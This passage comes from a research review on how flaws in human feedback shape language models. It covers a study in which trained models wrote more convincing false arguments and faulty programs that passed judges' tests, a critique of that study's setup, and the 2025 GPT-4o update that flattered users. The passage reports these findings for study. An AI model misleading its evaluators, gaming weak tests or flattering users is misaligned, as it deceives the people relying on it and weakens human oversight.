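| Reading, with a reward model trained on public chatbot comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% |
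| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' false arguments were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, but often passed every test the judges wrote. Less effort by the judges doesn't seem to explain the results, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

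The time limits applied to these final judgements, not to the training. The people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the programming reward came from automatic tests. The study therefore shows that models trained on an imperfect reward can become harder for hurried people to judge, not that hurried raters teach models to mislead.

The time limits probably made errors harder to catch. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, so nobody could read one properly in three minutes. Wen and colleagues had no comparison group without a time limit, so we don't know how many of the errors people would have caught with more time.

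In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll questioned that paper's training setup after examining its code and rerunning one of its two reading experiments. They found that the policy received only the start of each passage, which contained too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it against the text.

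Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but the newer model or the added reasoning also made a difference.

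Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human tests, the other reading experiment or the training on programs, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. The original study's first author told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other aids for checking an argument. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens under realistic conditions.

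Human raters who have no access to a source, or no time to read it, could also have to judge an argument by how it sounds. But a reward model without the passage is a more extreme case than a hurried rater, so these results can't show how much harm a time target does.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

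Changing the weight of a reward can change which answer scores higher overall, even if nobody's judgement changes. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and user ratings 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.4 points, but at 60% and 40% the flattering one wins by 0.2.

The ratings came from users judging their own conversations, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve tired raters or vendor rules. Shapira and colleagues expect agreement to be most attractive when users rate their own conversations. They also cite an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness. People would like agreement regardless of OpenAI's training process, but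 OpenAI chose to reward it and decided how much it should count.

OpenAI also released the model despite warnings from some expert testers that its behaviour felt slightly off. The automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. But the trial relied partly on the same kind of user feedback as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no dedicated test for it.

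The ratings may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, while its later statement gave an early assessment that a combination of changes was responsible. Neither reports a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

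### Links that nobody has measured

None of these four cases traces a change in behaviour to fatigue, drift or turnover. The table lists the closest published evidence for each step from those conditions to a deployed model. Laboratories may have unpublished results.

| Step | Fatigue | Drift | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition changes comparisons of chatbot answers | Du's figures from 15 raters, with no defined quality measure | Ziegler and colleagues' remark about 1-to-10 scores, without figures | Differences between groups, but no measured change of raters |
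| The changed comparisons alter the reward model | No measurement | No measurement | OpenAI's test on raters left out of training, who were similar to the rest |
| The altered reward model changes the policy | No measurement | No measurement | Experiments with AI judges that held different values |
| The change survives in the deployed model | No measurement | No measurement | No measurement |

Other results cover only part of this chain. The 18.6% figure from Ghafouri and colleagues describes labels, not a model trained on them. Wolf and colleagues trained policies over several rounds, but they used a simulated judge.

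To measure the effect of fatigue, a laboratory could randomly assign raters to short or long sessions and have both groups judge the same pairs. It would then train a reward model and several policies on each set of labels, and ask rested raters to compare the policies' outputs without knowing which labels were used. Several policies are necessary because training runs can differ even with the same labels. The laboratory could test for drift or turnover in the same way, using labels from different rounds or groups of raters, as long as everyone judged the same pairs.

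Even this experiment would not show the effect on a released model. Developers combine human comparisons with AI judges, automatic checks and other training, any of which could hide or strengthen the effect. Measuring the final result would require repeating the full training process with each set of labels.
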